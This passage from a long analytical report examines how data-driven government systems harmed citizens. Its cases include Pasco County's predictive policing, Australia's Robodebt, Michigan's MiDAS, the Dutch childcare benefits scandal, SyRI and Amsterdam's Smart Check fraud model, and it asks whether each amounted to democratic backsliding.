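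The *Tampa Bay Times* exposed the programme in 2020. Its reporters counted more than 12,500 checks on people the algorithm had picked out, and found that one aim was to make them leave the county (Brewminate). Four residents sued in federal court in March 2021. The sheriff's office denied that the programme was predictive policing. It said the programme relied on criminal histories and on signs that a pupil was at risk, and that it served the community (Insurance Journal, 2021).

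The lawsuit forced the office to disclose internal records. In one email, a deputy described the aim as making people on the list "move away or go to prison". Another deputy listed helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses as his greatest achievement of the year, and his supervisor praised him for it. Body-camera footage showed a deputy telling a mother that she was getting citations because her son was on the list.

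The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before trial. The office admitted that the home visits had gone beyond what the Fourth Amendment allows an officer who knocks on a door without a warrant. It also admitted violating the plaintiffs' right to due process and their First Amendment right to family relationships. It promised never to restart the programme, and the court kept the power to enforce that promise. The plaintiffs received $105,000. In a statement quoted in FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, the office said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" and noted that a court had found its written policies constitutional. That finding is consistent with the office's admissions, since the worst abuses lay in what deputies did with the list.

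A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented this. Even if everyone on the list had gone on to commit a burglary, deputies would have had no right to keep fining their mothers for overgrown grass until the families moved away.

### Britain's expanding use and the EU's partial ban

A 2025 investigation found predictive systems in almost three-quarters of British police forces, according to Amnesty International UK's *Police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with crime predicting tech*. Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech* reports that at least 33 forces had used them, including 32 that had made predictions about places. Amnesty wants the systems banned because, it says, they learn from discriminatory records and direct more policing at poor and black communities. It also criticised gang profiling in Manchester that could put people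 on a database without evidence of an offence.

Police argue for predictive tools mostly on the grounds of limited resources, since a force cannot patrol everywhere and crime is concentrated in a small number of places. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* lists the claimed advantages of hot-spot mapping: visible patrols that deter crime, efficient use of officers, and early work on specific problems such as knife crime, for which West Midlands Police has a prediction model. These aims are sensible, and people in high-crime areas have the most to gain from them. But the study adds that there is little research on the maps' accuracy, and that the existing research suggests it is low. Forces are therefore justifying the tools mainly by their aims, with little evidence of results.

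The British government has explored person-based prediction too. In 2025 Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project, originally called the homicide prediction project, which examined whether official records could help identify people likely to kill. The ministry said the work was for research only and used data on convicted offenders, but Statewatch said the documents also covered people without convictions. Later that year the government announced plans for an AI map that would predict where crime was likely to occur in England and Wales. It aimed to have the map running by 2030.

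Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether an individual will commit a crime using only profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics) or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to a crime. Germany's constitutional court separately limited automated police data analysis in 2023.

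The EU ban would apply to a system that scored people on their age, address and family background alone. It generally does not cover forecasts about places, and police may argue that a list like Chicago's does not rest *solely* on profiling because it also draws on arrests. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A points system in a spreadsheet, which is roughly how the plaintiffs' lawyers described Pasco's, might therefore fall outside the ban despite the harm it did. Britain has left the EU, so its police forces do not have to follow the ban at home.

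### Whether police used prediction against political opponents

None of these cases shows police using prediction against an opposition party, protesters or journalists, so none clearly meets the first condition for backsliding. In Oakland the concern was race and income. The Pasco sheriff identified people through arrests and school records, and the First Amendment violation he admitted concerned family ties, not political speech. His office came closest to weakening a check on its power when it refused to release documents about the programme to the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group. A Florida appeal court ruled that the refusal broke the state's public records law, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case.

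Over-policing could still distort elections indirectly if it made a group that mostly supports the opposition less likely to vote. The field trials measured crime, arrests and victimisation, not political participation, so we cannot tell from them whether this happens.

Sania and colleagues see predictive policing as a means of "anticipatory repression", which they define as pre-emptive coercion, intimidation and harassment to maintain control. Pasco's deputies did intimidate and harass people in advance, but there is no evidence that they did it to keep anyone in power. The method would need little change to serve that purpose. Officials choose what a model predicts, and a model trained on attendance at demonstrations would rank people just as one trained on arrests does. Deputies could then visit the people on that list and look for minor violations such as overgrown grass.

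The other two conditions are easier to meet. A Pasco family could contest a fine, but doing so did not change the list that had brought deputies to the door. The programme ran for about nine years before a newspaper exposed it. Lum and Isaac warned that software makes such problems harder to correct, because a police chief who once had to justify a patrol decision can now point to a calculation that appears neutral. The practice has also spread beyond local police. Techdirt, citing the news site 404 Media, reported in September 2026 that US Border Patrol units now analyse Americans' financial records to choose drivers for local officers to stop, none of them suspected of a specific crime.

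## Automated welfare debts: when the citizen must disprove the computer

Police who receive a crime forecast still need evidence against someone before they can make an arrest. Welfare agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan removed the need for further evidence. When data matching turned up a discrepancy, the agency issued a debt or a finding of fraud that stood unless the person disproved it. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which whoever claims money has to show that it is owed.

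The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody can find a payslip from five years ago, an agency that must prove the debt cannot collect it, but a welfare recipient who must disprove the debt has to pay.

### Income averaging in Robodebt

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, has compared its records with tax data since 2001. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), by two of the lawyers who brought that case, officials used to contact people about mismatches. If someone did not answer, officials asked their employer or bank what they had earned in each fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, replaced these inquiries with income averaging. If someone did not explain a mismatch or could not supply old payslips, the software took the income their employer had reported, averaged it over the period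 of employment, and treated the average as their income for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on a benefit, truthfully reporting no income. The employer tells the tax office that it paid A$26,000 that year. Averaging over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit. The size of the debt depends on the benefit's rules. In this simplified version, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

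| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850, although the person owes nothing. Centrelink often added a 10% penalty, which would raise the debt to A$6,435.

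Exact employment dates would have prevented this error, but employers only had to tell the tax office which financial year the income belonged to. Even exact dates would not have helped people whose hours varied. Almost four-fifths of those affected received payments for unemployed people, young people or students, groups that tend to have irregular work.

Deanna Amato, whose case ended the scheme, had worked full time until February and then moved to casual hours to study. She received a student payment for six fortnights between April and June. Averaging overstated her income in those fortnights almost fourfold and produced a debt of A$3,215. Centrelink sent eight letters to her old address, as Victoria Legal Aid reported in *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), and she learned of the debt only when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,710. After she sued,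 officials obtained her payslips and put the overpayment at A$1.48. Their own calculations, released later, showed that Centrelink had underpaid her by more than A$480.

Debts raised by default were predictable, because only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department. The later Royal Commission, a public inquiry, concluded that about 60% of reviews at full scale could be expected to end in debts that were probably wrong, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Despite this, in September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as it had previously handled in a year. In all, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, as the Federal Court of Australia recorded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia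 (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

### The legal flaw and the government's defence

Australian law bases each fortnightly benefit payment on the person's income in that fortnight. Under the test Victoria Legal Aid quoted in its court submissions, a debt arises "if, and only if" the person was not entitled to the money. An annual average cannot show what someone earned in a given fortnight, so on its own it cannot show that a debt exists.

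The government had this advice before the scheme began. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would have to change. The proposal cabinet ministers approved the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. To make the scheme lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier. The Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public.

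Ministers justified Robodebt as recovering taxpayers' money from people who had not been entitled to it. Centrelink had indeed overpaid some people, and irregular earnings are hard to report correctly. The department also argued that averaging was the best evidence available when a recipient supplied none. This is the most reasonable part of the defence, because an agency cannot let people escape a genuine debt by ignoring its letters. But the department had the legal power to get better evidence by demanding payslips and bank statements itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia pointed out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and it had used this power for years.

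Madeleine Masterton, another Victoria Legal Aid client, challenged a debt of A$3,725 in the Federal Court in February 2019. Within a week Centrelink cut it to A$603. It then recalculated the debt without averaging, found that she owed nothing, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The government could have avoided a ruling on averaging for as long as it kept cancelling the debts of the few people who sued. Victoria Legal Aid responded by filing Amato's case in June.

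In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. According to Victoria Legal Aid, six days later the government conceded in a letter to the court that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of Amato's tax refund were all unlawful. The judge made the orders with both sides' consent, so the government never had to defend the method at a full hearing.

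### Findings and compensation

In 2020 the government promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt based on averaging and to cancel the debts still outstanding. A class action settlement the following year added A$112 million. The new government elected in May 2022 set up the Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that several people who had received debt notices had died by suicide.

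The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of how each system works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

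The inquiry made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two class members used the documents to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Most eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove larger losses. The court expected the last individual claims to be paid by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

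Individual officials have faced few consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. It had found that Morrison allowed his colleagues to be misled. The anti-corruption commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while the cabinet proposal was being written and the other by misleading the ombudsman. It cleared Morrison and the other three of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, partly because key admissions they had made to investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

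### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's system went further by accusing people of fraud, which requires an intent to deceive, whereas an overpayment can be an honest mistake. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). When the software found a discrepancy between what a claimant and an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came in time, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud by default. Claimants also said in court that the software spread earnings evenly over a calendar quarter, so someone who had worked for only part of the quarter appeared to have concealed income.

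The agency applied MiDAS to claims dating back to 2007, so many notices concerned benefits people had stopped receiving years before. Michigan's auditor found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The state meanwhile added large penalties automatically and seized wages and tax refunds.

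Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found 93% of fraud findings were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* notes that this rate applied to findings no human had reviewed. A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The Ford School puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

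Automatic findings stopped in 2015, but the litigation continued for years. A car workers' union and several of the accused settled one lawsuit in early 2017, and the agency said it would continue to delay collection during an appeal. A class action filed in 2015 took seven years to produce a US$20 million settlement, which the Michigan Attorney General announced in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). A judge gave final approval fifteen months later (Bridge Michigan, 2024). Four claimants who sued the contractors behind the software settled for US$180,000.

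### Why simple software did so much harm

Neither scheme needed machine learning. Centrelink had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, often with the recipient's agreement. The legal problem was that officials treated an estimate as proof. A model trained on past payslips might have estimated fortnightly earnings more accurately, but its estimate would still not have been evidence of what a particular person earned.

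Robodebt's scale made the errors worse as well as more numerous. The old reviews covered about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Royal Commission thought those files had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, so it reached many people who were less likely to owe anything substantial. The share of cases with real debts therefore fell just as the department withdrew the officials who could have told real debts from false ones.

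The department withdrew them to save money. Ministers expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and that forecast assumed people would use a website instead of dealing with staff. To push people online, the department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Asking employers for payslips would have prevented most of the false debts, but it would also have used up much of the staff time the scheme was meant to save. The website worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so much of it may be money the government was never owed.

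### Whether Robodebt was backsliding

The case for calling Robodebt backsliding rests on how the government defended it. Officials misled the ombudsman about its legality. When a tribunal rejected averaging, they corrected that person's debt and kept using the method on everyone else. In early 2017, after the press had reported many false debts and a Centrelink worker had spoken to a journalist, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, countered criticism by using information about welfare recipients in the media. The Royal Commission found that this discouraged people from criticising the scheme and called it an abuse of power. Figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response* to the Commission imply that about four-fifths of the reviews came after that point, so most of the people affected received their notices when the government had good reason to know that the method was wrong.

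However, there is no evidence that the software singled out government opponents. The government also conceded when a court was about to rule. It later lost power in an ordinary election, and its successor opened the files.

Like the imaginary tax office's false bills, the data matching itself does not meet the first condition of the test for backsliding. The cover-up is harder to classify, because deceiving an ombudsman weakens a check on government, and a recipient whose personal details might appear in a newspaper has a reason to keep quiet. These tactics helped keep an unlawful scheme running for more than two years. Ordinary remedies did little for most people. Only 1.1% of debts went through a formal internal review, and many reviewers used averaging again.

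Even so, Robodebt is better described as mass unlawful administration, protected by a serious but temporary evasion of oversight. The government did not reduce the powers of the courts or the ombudsman, and it obeyed the Federal Court. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies must respond to the ombudsman, which should make a similar deception harder. MiDAS is further from backsliding, since nothing suggests that Michigan chose its targets for their politics and the state made automatic findings for less than two years, although the people it accused waited far longer for compensation.

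## Welfare fraud risk scores: choosing whom to investigate

Agencies in Australia and Michigan used software to make accusations that people then had to disprove. Other welfare agencies use software one step earlier, to choose which claimants their staff should investigate. An official then examines the case and decides, so no one loses money because of a high score alone. But an investigation is a burden even for people who have done nothing wrong. In Amsterdam, investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may arrive late during the investigation.

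### From old case files to a new investigation

Amsterdam let outsiders see in unusual detail how such a score works. Its model, Smart Check (SlimmeCheck in Dutch), was meant to screen welfare applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data scientists began with 3,400 past investigations. The software looked for characteristics that were more common in cases where investigators had found a problem, and combined 15 of them into a formula. These included an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains that the formula scored each new application and that those scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

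Past investigations can bias a risk score. Suppose a city has two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 50 people in each group have made a serious error. Because staff distrust group A, they have investigated 400 randomly chosen claimants from A but only 100 from B. They found 20 errors in A and 5 in B. If the training data cover only the people whom staff investigated, the imbalance does not bias the score, because the error rate is 5% in both groups. But if the agency counts everyone else as error-free, the rate appears to be 2% in A and 0.5% in B, and the software will treat A as four times as risky.

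The other problem is that investigators can record errors where there are none. If they did this in 5% of group A's correct files, they would add 19 false cases to the 20 real ones. A's error rate would then appear to be almost 10%, twice B's, even in data limited to investigated cases. Amsterdam used only investigated cases, so mistaken findings were its main risk. The city admitted that its staff were partly subjective in judging which cases deserved investigation.

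An agency cannot solve this by leaving ethnicity out of the data, because other facts can stand in for it, as addresses could in PredPol's case. People with low scores for Dutch language skills, for example, usually grew up speaking another language. Amsterdam excluded nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. Its first model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens.

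### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known European case involved much more than a risk score. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with the lowest incomes, and parents must pay the rest. The tax authority ran the scheme under a 2005 law with no exception for hardship. It treated entitlement as all or nothing, so a parent could lose the entire benefit over a minor fault such as a missing signature. If childcare cost €10,000 a year and the state paid €9,000, a parent who paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000 might have to repay the full €9,000 because of the €100 shortfall.

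The demands averaged €27,500 to €30,000, according to the University of Antwerp. Parents had to pay at once, and some families lost their homes. Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out the standard repayment plan.

Political pressure made enforcement harsher. In 2013 a broadcaster revealed that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants claim Dutch housing and healthcare allowances and leave the country. Parliament insisted on stricter fraud prevention, and the tax authority set up a team to investigate childminding agencies. The team often treated all of an agency's clients as suspects, assuming that 80% of them were guilty. At one agency in Eindhoven, visits to 16 childminders produced no evidence of fraud, but in April 2014 officials still classified 317 of its clients, almost all of whom had dual nationality, as fraudsters.

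By the usual estimate, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019, though Pulitzer Center puts the number at nearly 35,000. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case, and one of the authority's own lawyers also objected. Two news organisations made the scandal widely known in September 2018. For years, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had upheld demands for full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the authority could have weighed each family's circumstances all along.

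A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministries, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself. The government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office until 2024.

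In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the childcare benefit. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities by January 2014, but it still held them in May 2018 and had used such data in its risk system. In April 2022 the regulator fined the ministry another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which included some of the childcare parents and many other people (DutchNews, 2022). An internal investigation found that managers had told staff to use people's nationality and appearance to judge whether they might be fraudsters, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

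### How much of the scandal was the model's doing

The tax authority introduced its risk classification model in April 2013, eight years after the first wrongful accusations. Each month until November 2019, the model ranked new and changed applications for childcare and housing benefit. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores and decided whether to pay. During the check, new applicants got nothing, while existing recipients kept receiving their previous amount.

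Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input and gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship. The model also adjusted itself as new results came in. The officials who received a case could not see why it had scored highly, so they did not know what error to look for, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The report added that the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work, which rewarded officials for claiming as much as possible. A government analysis in 2022 found that a second input also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, poor and without Dutch nationality.

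A later government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), suggests that most victims came to officials' attention in some way other than through the risk model. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, of which about 26,000 were for childcare benefit (the match with the number of accused parents is a coincidence). Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. But of the more than 80,000 people selected, only about 5,500 were recognised victims of the scandal. Even if all of them were among the 26,000 accused parents, they would make up about a fifth of that group.

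The study also compared how officials treated the people they investigated. For childcare, the comparison group was parents whom officials had checked because their benefits were large. When a parent had not fully answered a letter, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases the model had selected and in 14 of 197 comparison cases. In the rest, they cut or stopped the benefit without a reminder. Treatment was severe in both groups, and slightly worse for people the model had not selected.

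This evidence is limited because the benefits agency's own staff reviewed the files, although two outside professors checked the method, and because the comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The study also did not test whether the model had selected the right people. Even if officials treat everyone they investigate equally harshly, foreigners suffer more of that harshness if their nationality makes them more likely to be investigated.

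Accounts of the scandal differ on how much the software mattered. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says an algorithm played "a leading role". Although Amnesty International's report was about the model, it called the model a small but important part of the scandal. Nederland Rechtsstaat, a Dutch site on constitutional law, argues that the injustice involved the legislature, the executive and the courts, and that a more accurate or explainable algorithm would not have prevented it.

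The evidence fits the last two views better. The model affected which families were investigated, while the repayment rule and the officials who enforced it determined how much those families could lose. A biased model would have caused unfair delays and some unfair corrections under a milder rule. If families had been selected at random under the actual rule, the harm would have been spread more evenly across nationalities, but families would still have lost everything over small mistakes. A highly accurate model could even have done more harm. The University of Antwerp attributes the first large group of victims to software that was very good at finding errors, used under a law that made no allowance for them.

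The scandal does not clearly meet the first condition for backsliding, since there is no evidence that officials chose families for their politics. The parliamentary committee did criticise the information the tax authority gave ministers, parliament, judges and the press, and withholding information weakens their oversight. Ordinary remedies also failed for years. But the courts were still independent when they agreed with the executive's reading of the law, and much of parliament had demanded the crackdown. A democracy can do great harm to an unpopular minority while its institutions remain free to object, as these eventually did.

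### SyRI and the right to know how a score works

While the childcare scandal was unfolding, campaigners took another Dutch system to court. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let the social affairs ministry link records from municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax authority and the immigration service. The software gave people points for warning signs, such as appearing to live with another claimant while registered at a different address. It gave more points for less likely signs. If someone's total passed a threshold and ministry analysts confirmed the result, the ministry could issue a "risk report" that marked the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

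The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that welfare fraud was a serious problem and the state could use new technology against it. But they ruled that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, largely because nobody outside the government could see or verify how SyRI worked. The government described the model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but it refused to disclose the model, the warning signs or how it had tested them. Without this information, people could not defend themselves against a risk report, and a court could not check whether the government's description was true.

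The same secrecy made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court found a risk that the model would pick up on poverty or an immigrant background, and found that outsiders could not check whether it had. It did not find that the software had discriminated against anyone in those districts.

The government justified the secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection, which is a reasonable concern. The court accepted that some secrecy could be lawful if other legal safeguards made up for it, but found none strong enough. The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, which were so broad that the judges could hardly imagine any personal information outside them. Each agency decided for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed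 a project as a whole before it began.

The judges said that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves, and they left in place a separate part of the law that let agencies exchange data. Privacy and civil rights groups won the case, but the court declared the claims of the two individuals who had joined them inadmissible. People who do not know that a system has flagged them are unlikely to sue, so giving organisations the right to sue may be the only practical way to get a secret system before a judge.

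### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 with these scandals in mind. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, consulted academics and the consulting firm Deloitte, and gave journalists the code. It also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs but then called for an end to the project. In a March 2022 letter, the council said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate.

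In 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined those that the model had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be victims of a wrong flag than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men fared worse than women. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the original model:

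| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The fourth shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

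This kind of conflict is unavoidable when an imperfect model scores groups with different rates of real problems. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, with 100 problem cases in the first and 200 in the second. For each group, a model finds 80% of the problem cases, but half of its flags are wrong. It wrongly flags 80 of the 900 blameless people in the first group (9%) and 160 of the 800 in the second (20%). Blameless people in the second group are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups.

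Amsterdam's figures imply that experts judged about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data to need investigation, and about 60% of the non-Dutch ones. If that difference was real, no adjustment could have made the model fair by every measure. If it came partly from the experts' own prejudice, all four measures were unreliable, since they were calculated as if the experts' judgements were correct.

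The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that each group would be wrongly investigated at the same rate. It reweighted the training data so that past cases counted for more if they involved a Western applicant with a real problem or a non-Western applicant without one, and other cases counted for less. This weakened the link in the data between an immigrant background and a problem. In tests, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city also found the model 20% more accurate than its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than other applicants.

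Between June and August 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. For each flagged application, one employee checked whether an investigation was necessary, a second carried it out, and a third decided on the benefit.

The model failed on both of the city's main aims. It led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased in a new direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that parents also fared worse, a group the city had not tested for.

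The excess of investigations probably arose because the threshold suited the training data but was too low for new applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare applicants in practice. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, since there were only about 1,600 applications, but the city could not show that the model was not discriminating.

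In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the Smart Check pilot, and a year later the city abandoned the project. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 paid to Deloitte, and the city had hoped it would save €2.4 million a year. Smart Check was the only one of the six AI systems that Sania and colleagues compared across democracies and autocracies that officials formally dismantled after bias audits.

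People involved in the pilot disagreed about its lessons. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had applied every recommended safeguard to "fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that reweighting might help migrants on average but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. He also objected to judging people by what others had done. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year or so to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased.

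De Zwart's objection to profiling does not depend on the results, so a better pilot would not have answered it. Berkers's point is hard to dismiss, because the city learned of its caseworkers' bias only by testing them alongside the model, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Still, stopping was defensible, because the city had justified a new intrusion by promising that it would be fairer and more effective, and the pilot supported neither claim. The Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

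### Fraud models elsewhere in Europe

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for fraud risk and investigated those with the highest scores. According to *Rotterdam Risk Score*, the model appeared to discriminate by gender and language skill. The scores also depended on caseworkers' impressions, so a person who seemed shy could get a higher score (Global Voices' *Undertones*, 2023). The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city has since stopped using the model.

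France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also said it had never audited its model for bias. In 2025 campaigners were challenging the model in court, arguing that it discriminated against disabled people and people on low incomes.

Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to choose which parents' claims for sick-child benefit to investigate. Journalists reported in 2024 that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners. Also in 2024, human rights campaigners found that Denmark's national benefits agency had up to 60 models for detecting fraud and error, including one for detecting ties to other countries. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An internal assessment released in 2024 found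 disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a human always made the final decision.

The European Union's AI Act will require agencies to register high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in welfare. But The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some of them until December 2027.

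### What the alternatives cost

Agencies argue that they have to choose whom to investigate somehow, and that methods other than risk scores also do harm. Until 2007, Amsterdam avoided choosing by visiting every applicant's home. This treated all applicants the same, but it intruded on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Caseworkers also make mistakes when they choose. Amsterdam found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of applications.

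Random selection treats everyone equally but wastes most of the effort. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks will find about 30 cases and trouble about 970 honest people. If a model can pick out a group in which 9% of applications are fraudulent, the agency needs only about 333 checks to find the same number of cases, and troubles about 303 honest people. The best argument for fraud scores is that fewer checks save money and are fairer to honest applicants. This argument holds only if the model performs better than the alternatives, and Smart Check did not.

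A risk score also makes bias more uniform. Caseworkers' prejudices differ, so an applicant who meets a hostile caseworker might have met a fair one the next day, but a model applies the same bias to everyone in the city. Researchers can, however, measure a model's bias by running it on thousands of files, which is much harder to do with several dozen employees. An agency can make both the model and the staff easier to check by choosing some investigations at random. The results would show how common errors are in each group, including among people whom neither the model nor the staff would have suspected.

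## Facial recognition at protests

Police at a demonstration mostly do not know who is in the crowd. That protects people who would not protest under their own names, such as a teacher afraid of losing their job or an immigrant with an application pending with the government they are marching against. Before facial recognition, a colleague or an officer could still recognise them, but identifying thousands of strangers took more detective work than any police force could spare.

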